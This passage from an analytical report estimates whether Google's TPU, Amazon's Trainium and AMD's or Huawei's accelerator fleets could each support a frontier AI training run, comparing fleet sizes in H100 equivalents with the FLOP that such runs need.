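
The gap between delivered and operating chips matters more. If TPUs start running a quarter after delivery, the 976,000 H100e shipped in late 2025, by Voronoi's count, were not yet in use, and the operating fleet was about 2.8 million H100e. The gap may have been wider, because Patel and colleagues report that Google could not deploy TPUs as fast as it wanted. Its main constraint was electricity, and it was slow to rent more space because a contract with a new data-centre supplier could take up to three years to negotiate.

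A pessimistic estimate, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval minus a full quarter's shipments, is 2.1 million H100e, a little over half the central figure.

### What the fleet could do in 100 days

TPUs have the same two-to-one ratio between 8-bit and 16-bit speed as the H100, so the base-case figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP per H100e in 100 days applies to them. The table shows this figure multiplied by the size of the fleet, along with the same calculation at 15 per cent utilisation.

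| TPU capacity at the end of 2025 | FLOP in 100 days at 35% | FLOP in 100 days at 15% | Share needed for 1.3 × 10^27 at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million H100e (low estimate, less one quarter) | 6.3 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 21% |
| 2.8 million (central estimate, less one quarter) | 8.4 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 16% |
| 3.1 million (low estimate) | 9.3 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 14% |
| 3.8 million (central estimate) | 1.1 × 10^28 | 4.9 × 10^27 | 11% |
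| 4.5 million (high estimate) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5.8 × 10^27 | 10% |

Every figure in the table is well above the size of a frontier run in 2025 or 2026. At 35 per cent utilisation, the delivered fleet could perform 18 to 27 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, and 7 to 10 times the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that is plausible for a 2026 run. The lowest figure, for 2.1 million H100e at 15 per cent utilisation, is 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of the 2026 run.

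Heavy use of reinforcement learning doesn't change this. If half of a 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run is RL, the run needs nearly one million H100e, which is about a quarter of the central estimate and a little under half of the harsh one.

The weaknesses in Epoch AI's method therefore hardly matter for runs of this size. Even at 15 per cent utilisation, Google's fleet would be too small for a 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run only if it were below 1 million H100e, which would mean that Epoch AI's central estimate was too high by a factor of almost four. Epoch AI's worst known error for a large fleet was its first count of Trainium2 chips, which was too high by a factor of 1.8.

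In the base case, a run of 10^28 FLOP needs 3.3 million H100e for 100 days, which is 88 per cent of the central estimate of Google's TPU stock in late 2025 and more than the low estimate. No owner would give nearly its whole fleet to one run for more than three months. Spread over nine months, the same run needs about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the central estimate, which is conceivable. The late-2025 stock was therefore clearly sufficient for the frontier runs of that time, but it is doubtful that it would be enough for a run of the size expected in 2027.

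Utilisation is probably higher than in the 15 per cent column, at least when Google is the user. Patel and colleagues give 30 per cent as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's chips, and believe that TPUs can do better than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They argue that Nvidia and AMD advertise peak speeds their chips can't sustain, because the power supply can't keep the chip running at the clock rate used in the calculation. Even in tests designed to get the most multiplication out of a chip, Nvidia's Hopper reached about 80 per cent of its advertised peak, Blackwell in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 series in the 50s or 60s. Google had less reason to inflate its peak speeds because it long built TPUs mainly for its own use.

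SemiAnalysis bases this judgement more on tests of the rival chips than on measurements of a Gemini run. If it is right, an H100e of TPU capacity is worth at least one H100. But Google's engineers have internal software tools that outside customers don't get, so a renter with little experience of TPUs might well end up in the 15 per cent column. Anthropic probably would not, because it employs former Google compiler specialists.

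The fleet also contains several generations of chip, and a single run works best on one. Accelerators in a run usually work in sync, so fast chips have to wait for slow ones, and a model divided to fit one chip's memory may not fit another's. The v6e's memory is especially limiting because it has only two stacks, compared with five on an H100. The whole-fleet figures in the table are therefore an upper bound that no real run would reach.

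A frontier run is small enough that this is not decisive. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so a run like Grok 4's needs about 72,000 of them for 100 days, or about eight of Google's largest TPUv7 pods. At $12,000 each, they would cost Google less than $900 million, about 7 per cent of what it spent on TPUs in 2025. The 1.3 × 10^27 run needs about 190,000, which would cost $2.3 billion. Less than half of the TPUs shipped in the last quarter of 2025 would have been enough for that run, if they were all of the same type.

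### Models that Google trained on TPUs alone

Google has several finished models, which are stronger evidence than capacity on paper. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short public document describing how the model was built and tested, Google DeepMind states that it trained the model using TPUs and its own software, JAX and Pathways. Gemini 3 Pro is not an adaptation of an earlier model, so this statement covers pre-training, which Patel and colleagues consider the hardest and most resource-intensive task for AI hardware. The training also included reinforcement learning.

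The phrase "trained using TPUs" does not strictly exclude other chips, but Patel and colleagues write that Google trained Gemini 3, like every earlier Gemini, entirely on TPUs. They also ranked Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the two best models in the world in November 2025. A developer with Google's fleet and engineers could therefore have reached the frontier of ability at that date without access to Nvidia's chips.

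Google had been training models on TPUs for years. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes training the largest first-generation Gemini model on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips in several data centres. Google trained the smaller models on TPUv4 or the cheaper v5e, so the v5e can be used for training even though Epoch AI classes it as an inference chip. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also reports using TPUs, for a 2025 reasoning model. Today's frontier runs are far larger, so these older runs matter mainly as evidence that Google's software is mature.

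Google continued to train models on TPUs in 2026. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) named TPUs as the training hardware for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robot-control model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a much larger step, on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and very probably trained it on TPUs too. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, which describes the TPUv7, Google says that it trains its models on the newest TPU generations and designs those chips with the researchers who build Gemini.

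Gemini 4 would be stronger evidence because it was a bigger effort. IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Google CEO Sundar Pichai as saying in July that the next generation needed a larger base model and that Google was putting very large resources into training it. A second version, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed in late October. According to 黄's *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* (2026), it ranked first on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on the same firm's index for coding agents.

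Outsiders can't learn the size of the training run from the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google doesn't give the number of chips, TPU generation, training time, parameter count, token count or total FLOP. Both methods for estimating a run from its inputs need some of these figures, so neither can be used here. The card is proof that TPUs can produce a model at the frontier of ability, but not that anyone has done 5 × 10^26 FLOP on them in one run. The evidence for that is still the capacity calculation.

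Google probably did most of the pre-training for Gemini 3 Pro on v5p or v6e chips, judging by the dates. The model's training data ended in January 2025, but production of the TPUv7 started only in the second half of that year. Google began offering the TPUv7 to cloud customers in November 2025, the same month it released the model. The v5p is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, and the v6e is slightly slower than the H100. If Google did use these older chips, it trained one of the best models of 2025 on hardware that was individually no faster than what Nvidia had been selling since 2022.

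### Growth in 2026 and the eighth generation

黄 reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to make $195 billion to $205 billion in capital investments in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. It invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter and spent more cash than it took in for the second quarter in a row.

By Epoch AI's shortcut, Google's purchases from Broadcom would come to roughly $27 billion in 2026 if they rose in line with its capital spending. At $12,000 each, that would buy about 2.25 million TPUv7s, or 5.2 million H100e, which is more than the entire TPU stock at the end of 2025. The delivered fleet would then be about 9 million H100e at the end of 2026.

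That estimate could be too high or too low. Memory has become scarce and expensive, so each dollar may have bought less. But 2 million H100e shipped in a single quarter of 2026, a faster pace that would add 8 million in a year. Some of those chips go to customers outside Google and so would not appear in its capital spending. At either pace, the fleet more than doubles in a year.

With a fleet of 9 million H100e, the larger run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would take 37 per cent of the fleet in the base case, instead of 88 per cent. That is still a large share for one run, and not all of the chips would be installed by the new year.

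Google has also announced the successor to the TPUv7. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes two chips, the TPU 8t for very large training jobs and the TPU 8i for inference. A full 8t pod has 9,600 chips and runs at 121 exaFLOPS (1.21 × 10^20 FLOP per second), nearly three times the speed of a TPUv7 pod. Google claims the 8t gives up to 2.7 times as much performance per dollar in large-scale training (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

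Dividing the pod's speed by its number of chips gives 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each 8t, against 4.6 × 10^15 for a TPUv7. SiliconANGLE attributes a doubling of throughput to holding each number in fewer bits, which suggests that the 8t figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100e is based on 8-bit arithmetic. If so, an 8t counts as about 3.2 H100e rather than 6.4, and is about 40 per cent faster than a TPUv7 rather than nearly three times as fast. A developer would need to train in 4 bits to get the full benefit.

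The date is also slightly uncertain. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives late 2027 as the target for both chips. Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, wrote in April 2026 that they would be generally available later that year, and he is the better source. Either way, the eighth generation contributed little to the fleet that trained the models of 2026 and will instead affect the runs of 2027.

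The split into two chips will also make the H100e total a little less informative. Vahdat says both chips can handle training and inference, but Google gave the 8i the memory speed that inference needs and the 8t more raw arithmetic and faster links between chips. If a large share of future TPUs are 8is, the part of the fleet best suited to a frontier run will be smaller than the total implies.

### Anthropic's TPU contracts

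Until 2026, only Google could have devoted a TPU fleet to a frontier run. Anthropic's contracts give it access on that scale too. The first contract, which Google and Anthropic confirmed in October 2025, covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of electrical capacity, due to come into service in 2026. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic would rent 600,000 TPUv7s through Google's cloud business for an estimated $42 billion and buy the other 400,000 from Broadcom for about $10 billion.

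The purchased chips cost about $25,000 each, roughly double Epoch AI's figure of $12,000 for Google. Most of the difference is probably extra hardware rather than profit, because Broadcom sells Anthropic finished racks, while Epoch AI's figure covers only the chip module, without networking. Fluidstack, a cloud company, installs the racks outside Google's buildings, in data centres that belong to former cryptocurrency miners.

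A million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e, or about 60 per cent of the TPU fleet at the end of 2025. In the base case, they could perform 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The 400,000 that Anthropic is buying could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 in the same time, twice what the plausible 2026 run requires. At 15 per cent utilisation, those 400,000 would perform 1.2 × 10^27, just short of the requirement.

Anthropic (2026) says that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs as well as TPUs, and that Amazon is still its main training partner. Claude is therefore not evidence that a company outside Google can complete a frontier run on TPUs alone. But Patel and colleagues list TPUs among the hardware Anthropic used to train Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which shows that engineers outside Google can use them for serious training.

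In April 2026 Anthropic signed a second agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027, nearly all of them in the United States. The Next Web reports the amount as 3.5 gigawatts. The first contract implies that a gigawatt supports at most about 2.3 million H100e, so 3.5 gigawatts would support up to about 8 million at the TPUv7's efficiency. Vahdat says the eighth generation does up to twice as much work per watt, so the total could be higher.

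Eight million H100e is more than double the TPU fleet of late 2025. That much capacity could perform about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled to $30 billion between the end of 2025 and April 2026, and it will need much of the new capacity to serve its customers. But a run of 10^28 FLOP would use only a little over 40 per cent of the capacity during those 100 days.

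## Are Amazon's Trainium chips enough for a frontier run?

Anthropic had a large non-Nvidia fleet to train on before it signed its TPU contracts. Amazon designs its own accelerators at Annapurna Labs, a chip company it bought, and installs them in the data centres of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The main line is Trainium. Trainium2 came out in late 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025.

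A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's peak speed and a similar amount of memory, but it is much cheaper. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each one costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Amazon does much of the design itself and pays its outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, far less than Google pays Broadcom. A run like Grok 4's would need about 250,000 Trainium2s for 100 days in the base case (16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation). At $4,000 each, they would cost about $1 billion, slightly more than the TPUv7s needed for the same run.

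Amazon owns the Trainium chips, but Anthropic is by far their largest user. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is the only big outside customer for Trainium2 and uses much more of it than Amazon needs for its own services. A frontier run on Trainium would therefore most likely be Anthropic's.

### How many Trainium chips Amazon has

Unlike the TPU estimate, the Trainium count is based on a figure from the chips' owner. Amazon (2026) reported in its results of 5 February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the figure was over 1.4 million, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. A fleet of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is equivalent to about 0.92 million H100e.

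It isn't clear whether "landed" means delivered or running. If it means running, Amazon had received more chips than that. But the figure seems to describe early February, so the stock at the end of December was probably a little smaller. These effects would partly offset each other, and Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10 per cent.

Estimates of how many first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips Amazon deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Each is about 30 per cent as fast as a Trainium2, so even a million of them come to only about 0.2 million H100e. These older chips account for the gap between 0.92 million and the 1.1 million H100e given earlier for all of Amazon's chips, and they would be of little use in a frontier run.

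Amazon's Trainium2 fleet is large enough for a frontier run in theory, but it has much less spare capacity than Google's fleet. In the base case, its 0.92 million H100e could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than five times the compute of Grok 4's run and about twice the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP plausible for a 2026 run. At 15 per cent utilisation, the total falls to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly less than the 2026 run would need.

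### The estimate that was 80 per cent too high

Epoch AI published its earlier figure of 2.5 million Trainium2s a month before Amazon's disclosure. It had started from Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built mainly for Anthropic, and scaled up:

total Trainium2 = chips at Rainier ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s

Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that two Rainier sites had about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, some 714,000 in Indiana and 320,000 in Mississippi. The two shares were much less certain. Epoch AI puts the first share at 70 to 85 per cent, because SemiAnalysis had estimated that about 15 per cent of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was older than Rainier. Epoch AI calls its range for the second, 60 to 90 per cent, a rough guess.

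The formula gives 2.5 million chips when both shares are at the bottom of their ranges and 1.35 million, close to what Amazon disclosed, when both are at the top. Epoch AI's later simulation over the whole range has a central value of 1.9 million and an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which includes Amazon's figure.

The first estimate therefore went wrong in extrapolating from Rainier to the rest of the fleet. Its count of chips at the Rainier sites may well have been about right. But its total of 2.5 million requires nearly 1.5 million Trainium2s elsewhere, and Amazon's figure allows fewer than 400,000. Rainier held about three quarters of all Trainium2s, rather than the roughly two fifths the first estimate implied.

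There were hints of this at the time. Amazon's revenue from Trainium2 grew 150 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, as Rainier was coming into service, which is hard to explain if most of the chips were elsewhere. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million, which proved more accurate than the estimate inferred from photographs of the finished buildings.

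The error in the first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 stock doesn't change whether the chips are enough for a run the size of Grok 4's. It does matter for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which needs 1.0 million H100e for 100 days at 15 per cent utilisation. The first estimate put the stock at about 1.65 million H100e, well above that requirement, but the corrected estimate is slightly below it.

### Project Rainier

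Rainier's main site is at New Carlisle, Indiana. Builders began clearing the land in February 2024, and seven buildings were running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's timeline, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Four more were running by late December 2025, bringing the site to 471,000 H100e. By October 2026 the site had 18 buildings and 818,000 H100e, and could draw 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it first, ahead of Colossus 2.

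Outsiders can't see the racks, so Epoch AI estimates computing capacity largely by counting roofs. It assumes that a building starts running about five months after its roof is finished, or sometimes later if the generators or cooling look incomplete. It counts each of the first 16 buildings as about 43,000 H100e. In an October 2025 interview, the head of AWS said about 500,000 Trainium2s were running in Indiana, which fits that estimate for the seven buildings then open. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings as 66,000 H100e each. It probably assumes they use Trainium3, because they have the same computing per megawatt as later buildings for which it assumes that chip.

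Two Mississippi sites probably also belong to Rainier. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts the Canton site at 214,000 H100e since June 2025, with no new buildings in service by the following summer. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* puts the Ridgeland site at 171,000 H100e from May 2026. Epoch AI marks Anthropic's use of both sites as speculative. Rainier may also have a site in Pennsylvania, according to an unnamed source cited in Albergotti (2025), *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*.

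The table multiplies these capacities by what one H100e can do in 100 days.

| Trainium capacity | H100e | FLOP in 100 days at 35% | FLOP in 100 days at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, December 2025 | 471,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^26 |
| Indiana, October 2026 | 818,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| All Trainium2s, early 2026 | 920,000 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Indiana and both Mississippi sites, October 2026 | 1.2 million | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

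Epoch AI sometimes rounds the Indiana site's capacity at the end of 2025 to 500,000 H100e, which would give 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. With either figure, the site could have supplied almost three times Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, and slightly more than the 1.3 × 10^27 run used. Even at 15 per cent utilisation, it would have exceeded Grok 4's total. All this capacity is on one campus, so the run would not have needed to link distant sites.

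Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the larger run harder. If half its FLOP go to RL, the run needs nearly a million H100e, which is twice what the Indiana site had at the end of 2025 and more than it has now. To use only that site, the developer would have to extend training to about seven months at the end-of-2025 capacity, or four at the October 2026 capacity. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take the enlarged site more than 13 months in the base case, even without heavy use of RL.

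The site's capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the end of 2025 is 500,000 to 1 million Trainium2s, enough for about 1.0 to 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Amazon's February release, which also gave the 1.4 million total, described Rainier as having "500,000+" chips, the bottom of that interval. Amazon may have repeated its October number. If the figure was current, the site could have supplied twice the compute of Grok 4's run in 100 days, but not enough for the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run.

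Press reports disagree on the number of chips. Albergotti wrote in late October 2025 that Claude was already running on a million Trainium2s, while The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025) gave 500,000, with a million planned by the end of the year. The lower figure fits better with what Amazon was telling investors at the time. Albergotti also quotes an Amazon engineer, Ron Diamant, who put Rainier's potential at 1,300 exaFLOPS. Across a million chips, that is 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, or 66 per cent of an H100's 8-bit peak. This supports the conversion rate used here, although Diamant's figure is a peak speed, not a measurement of a training run.

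### Has anyone trained a frontier model on Trainium alone?

There is no public evidence that anyone has done a frontier training run on Trainium. Google names TPUs as the training hardware in its Gemini 3 Pro documentation, but no comparable documentation links a particular Claude model to Trainium.

Jassy made the most specific statement in October 2025, when he told investors that Anthropic was training the next version of Claude on 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). He didn't name the model or say which stage of training he meant. If he meant Claude Opus 4.5, which came out within a month, its training also used TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. If he meant a later model, neither company has publicly said which.

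Also, one run probably did not have all 500,000 chips to itself. The day before Jassy spoke, Albergotti reported that most of Rainier's chips were serving Claude's users. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose. Both accounts can be true if Jassy meant that the training took place on the cluster, not that the run had all of it. A run that stops every morning can still produce a good model, but it uses much less of the site's computing capacity than assumed in the table.

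Anthropic has confirmed only that it uses all three makes of chip and matches each job to the chip that suits it. It also calls Amazon its main training partner, which would be odd if it used Trainium only for inference. But both statements would also be true if Anthropic pre-trained on Trainium and did reinforcement learning elsewhere, did the reverse, or trained different Claude models on different chips.

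Earlier Claude models don't show whether Trainium is enough, because Anthropic trained the Claude 3 generation on GPU clusters. Amazon and Anthropic compared Rainier with those clusters when they announced that it would have five times the performance. Amazon's own models might also provide evidence. Its open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, was designed jointly with a chip called Trainium3SR, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's annual cloud conference. But the report describes the model's inference speed, 2,200 tokens a second, rather than its training.

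The case for Trainium as a complete substitute for Nvidia's chips is weaker than the case for TPUs, more because of its record of use than its hardware. A developer that moves some stages of training to other chips may do so for price or convenience, or because Trainium handles those stages badly, and outsiders can't tell which. Until somebody reports training a frontier model entirely on Trainium, or at least the utilisation that a large run achieved, the 15 per cent column deserves more weight for Trainium than for Google's own use of TPUs.

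### Trainium3 and the capacity due in 2026

Amazon sells Trainium3 in groups of up to 144 chips, which together reach 362 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025). Each chip therefore has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 1.27 H100e, nearly twice that of a Trainium2. The 16-bit figures used here apply to Trainium3 only if its 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak.

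Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its count for the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of the chips that year, which would have added 230,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of the Trainium2 stock. But few can have reached data centres by then, because Trainium3 only started shipping at the beginning of 2026, according to Jassy (Amazon, 2026). Customers had already reserved nearly all of the supply by the time he wrote.

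No disclosure for 2026 is as clear as the 1.4 million figure. With its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which is about 2.25 million a year across all makes. The annual number of chips has barely risen, so most of the growth in capacity must come from newer, faster chips.

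The split between Trainium and Nvidia chips has to be guessed. AWS plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If 1 million of the chips AWS currently installs each year are Nvidia's, about 1.25 million are Trainium. Those would add 0.8 million H100e a year if they were all Trainium2s, or 1.6 million if all Trainium3s. That would put Amazon's own chips at 1.9 to 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2026. The range should probably be wider, given how the last inference of this kind turned out.

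Anthropic's contracts allow a second, rougher estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic signed an expansion with Amazon that, according to Epoch AI, aims to have one gigawatt of Trainium online during the year. Epoch AI's figures for the Indiana site imply that a gigawatt can power about 0.75 million H100e of Trainium2s or 1.05 million H100e of Trainium3s. In the base case, those chips could perform between 2.2 and 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The buildings that opened in Indiana and at Ridgeland between January and October 2026 can draw about 640 megawatts. If all of them count towards the target, Amazon had reached nearly two thirds of it with ten weeks of the year left.

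Anthropic is no longer the only frontier developer committed to Trainium. In July, Amazon (2026) reported a multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitment from OpenAI. More of the fleet will therefore be divided between the two companies, and neither can use the other's share.

Amazon's Trainium fleet, at about two million H100e, is ample for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, even at 15 per cent utilisation. It is too small for a run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which needs 3.3 million H100e in the base case. Over nine months, the same run needs 1.2 million, roughly half the fleet or all the capacity in Indiana and Mississippi combined. For the largest runs expected in 2027, Trainium is therefore in about the same position as the TPU fleet was at the end of 2025.

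智东西 reports that Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3. A year earlier, the target was six times. Amazon stated that earlier target for 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain in H100e may be smaller. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon intends to start offering Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. Until then, developers can train on Trainium only in Amazon's data centres.

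## Are AMD's or Huawei's chips enough when many owners hold them?

Google and Amazon own nearly all the accelerators they design, so the total for each design family is close to what one company could use. AMD and Huawei sell theirs to many owners, so no single owner controls the total. Meta, Microsoft and a government laboratory may each own AMD Instinct chips, for example, but none of them can use the others' chips without a contract.

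AMD had delivered about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Huawei about 0.7 million. The table shows what share of each fleet one developer would need for a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Run | Utilisation | H100e needed | Share of Instinct fleet | Share of Ascend fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 35% | 167,000 | 13% | 24% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 15% | 390,000 | 31% | 55% |
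| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 35% | 435,000 | 35% | 61% |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 15% | 1.0 million | 82% | more than all of it |

The Instinct fleet has more capacity on paper than Amazon's Trainium2s, which are enough for either run at 35 per cent utilisation. Whether the Instinct fleet is enough depends on how much of it the largest owner has.

### From AMD's revenue to a number of chips

AMD reports a single figure for data-centre revenue, $12.6 billion in 2024, which combines server processors and Instinct GPUs. Epoch AI estimates the GPU portion from AMD's disclosures that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year and that quarterly sales of the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. For the other quarters, it assumes that Instinct's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 30 per cent at the start of the year to 47 per cent at the end.

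AMD's main chip of 2024 was the MI300X, which sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000. Large customers such as Microsoft paid close to the lower figure. At those prices, $5 billion spent only on MI300Xs would have bought 333,000 to 500,000 of them. Each counts as 1.32 H100e, so the total would have been 440,000 to 660,000 H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes two less powerful chips, and its quarterly estimates for the year add up to about 480,000 chips and 550,000 H100e.

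AMD gave no such figure for 2025. American export controls blocked the MI308, a version made for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. Demand was also weak for the MI325X, which had more memory than the MI300X but was no faster. Epoch AI thinks Instinct's share of AMD's data-centre revenue fell to about 30 per cent in the second quarter, then recovered when the much faster MI350 series arrived.

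AMD sold 0.47 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the first three quarters of 2025. Adding Voronoi's fourth-quarter figure of 226,000 brings the year's total to about 0.69 million, about 25% more than in 2024. Nvidia's shipments almost tripled over the same period.

The model's estimate that AMD sold 110,000 MI300As in 2024 looks odd. The MI300A is designed for scientific computing, and El Capitan, the American government's supercomputer for nuclear-weapons research, took only 44,500. The model's estimated sales also peak in the fourth quarter, although according to Epoch AI's notes they tapered off after the third. Other laboratories may have bought the remaining MI300As. If they didn't, and the money was spent on MI300Xs instead, the size of the whole fleet would change by less than 2 per cent.

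A bigger worry is how much useful computing an H100e of Instinct capacity provides. In the tests that Patel and colleagues describe, MI300 chips reached only 50 to 70 per cent of their advertised speed. A developer who got 35 per cent utilisation from an MI300X would therefore be using at least half of what the chip can do under ideal conditions. That is possible, but the 35 per cent rows of the table are optimistic for AMD.

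### How much the largest owner has

AMD doesn't disclose what share of its chips each customer buys, and few analysts have tried to estimate it. Epoch AI relies on estimates from 2024 that attribute most Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft, and extends them to 2025 with less confidence.

If Meta and Microsoft together held more than half of the Instinct fleet at the end of 2025, the larger of the two held more than a quarter, which gives a rough lower limit of 310,000 H100e. That would easily cover a run like Grok 4's at 35 per cent utilisation, but perhaps not at 15 per cent. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP needs 435,000 H100e even at 35 per cent. If the two companies held three quarters of the fleet in equal shares, each would have about 465,000, barely enough for that run.

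Like the TPU totals, these are upper limits on what either company could put into one run. El Capitan is smaller, at about 44,000 H100e, but its chips are all in one machine. It would need more than a year to match Grok 4's run, even if the government used it for nothing else.

A developer can rent chips instead of owning them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, and that Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main suppliers. A developer could therefore use a cloud company's Instinct chips. But renting from many small owners would require many contracts for chips in many places, and a developer would have little apparent reason to do that while it could get a large block of Nvidia chips from one supplier.

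Meta is the only large Instinct owner that also trains its own frontier models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* maps developers to their training chips and links Meta to both AMD and Google chips. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes the map as a minimum because developers disclose so little. The link to AMD doesn't establish that Meta trained a large model on AMD chips from start to finish.

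### What developers have trained on Instinct chips

The best-documented models trained on Instinct chips come from Zyphra, a small San Francisco company. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025) describe how Zyphra trained ZAYA1-base with AMD's GPUs, network cards and software in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*. They call their work the first large-scale study of pre-training a mixture-of-experts model purely on AMD hardware. ZAYA1-base has 8.3 billion parameters, with 760 million active for each token.

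Zyphra trained the model on 14 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Grok 4's run used nearly 8,000 times as much.

Zyphra's larger model closes some of the gap. *ZAYA1-74B-Preview* describes a model with 74 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, trained on about 18 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of GPT-4's training compute and less than a thousandth of Grok 4's. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* describes a model that AMD trained itself, with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Even if it had been trained on 20 trillion tokens, that model would have taken less compute than ZAYA1-74B.

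The gap in the number of chips is smaller, though still large. AMD reports that Zyphra's cluster has 1,536 MI300Xs, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. A run like Grok 4's would need about 126,000 MI300Xs for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, 82 times as many as Zyphra's cluster has. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 330,000, almost exactly as many as AMD sold in 2024.

Anthony and colleagues conclude that AMD's hardware, network and software are mature enough for competitive large-scale pre-training. Some of them work for AMD, but the claim has some support. Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief scientist, told AMD that the cluster reached stable training in about two weeks, and that converting programs written for Nvidia's chips was fairly straightforward. Making the converted code run fast took most of the effort.

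However, a model as small as ZAYA1 avoids much of what makes a frontier run difficult. An MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as an H100, so each chip could hold a complete copy of ZAYA1-base's parameters. Zyphra gave every chip different text to process and had the chips combine their results after each step. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers have to split it across chips that must exchange data during each step as well as after it.

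AMD's design slows that exchange when only some of a server's chips take part. The eight MI300Xs in a server connect directly to one another, with 64 gigabytes a second on each link. Two chips working as a pair can use only the link between them, and a chip reaches its full speed of about 450 gigabytes a second only when all eight take part. Nvidia's servers pass the data through a switch, which lets any two chips communicate at full speed, and most training software is written for such a switch. Wherever it could, Zyphra either split a piece of work across all eight chips in a server or didn't split it at all.

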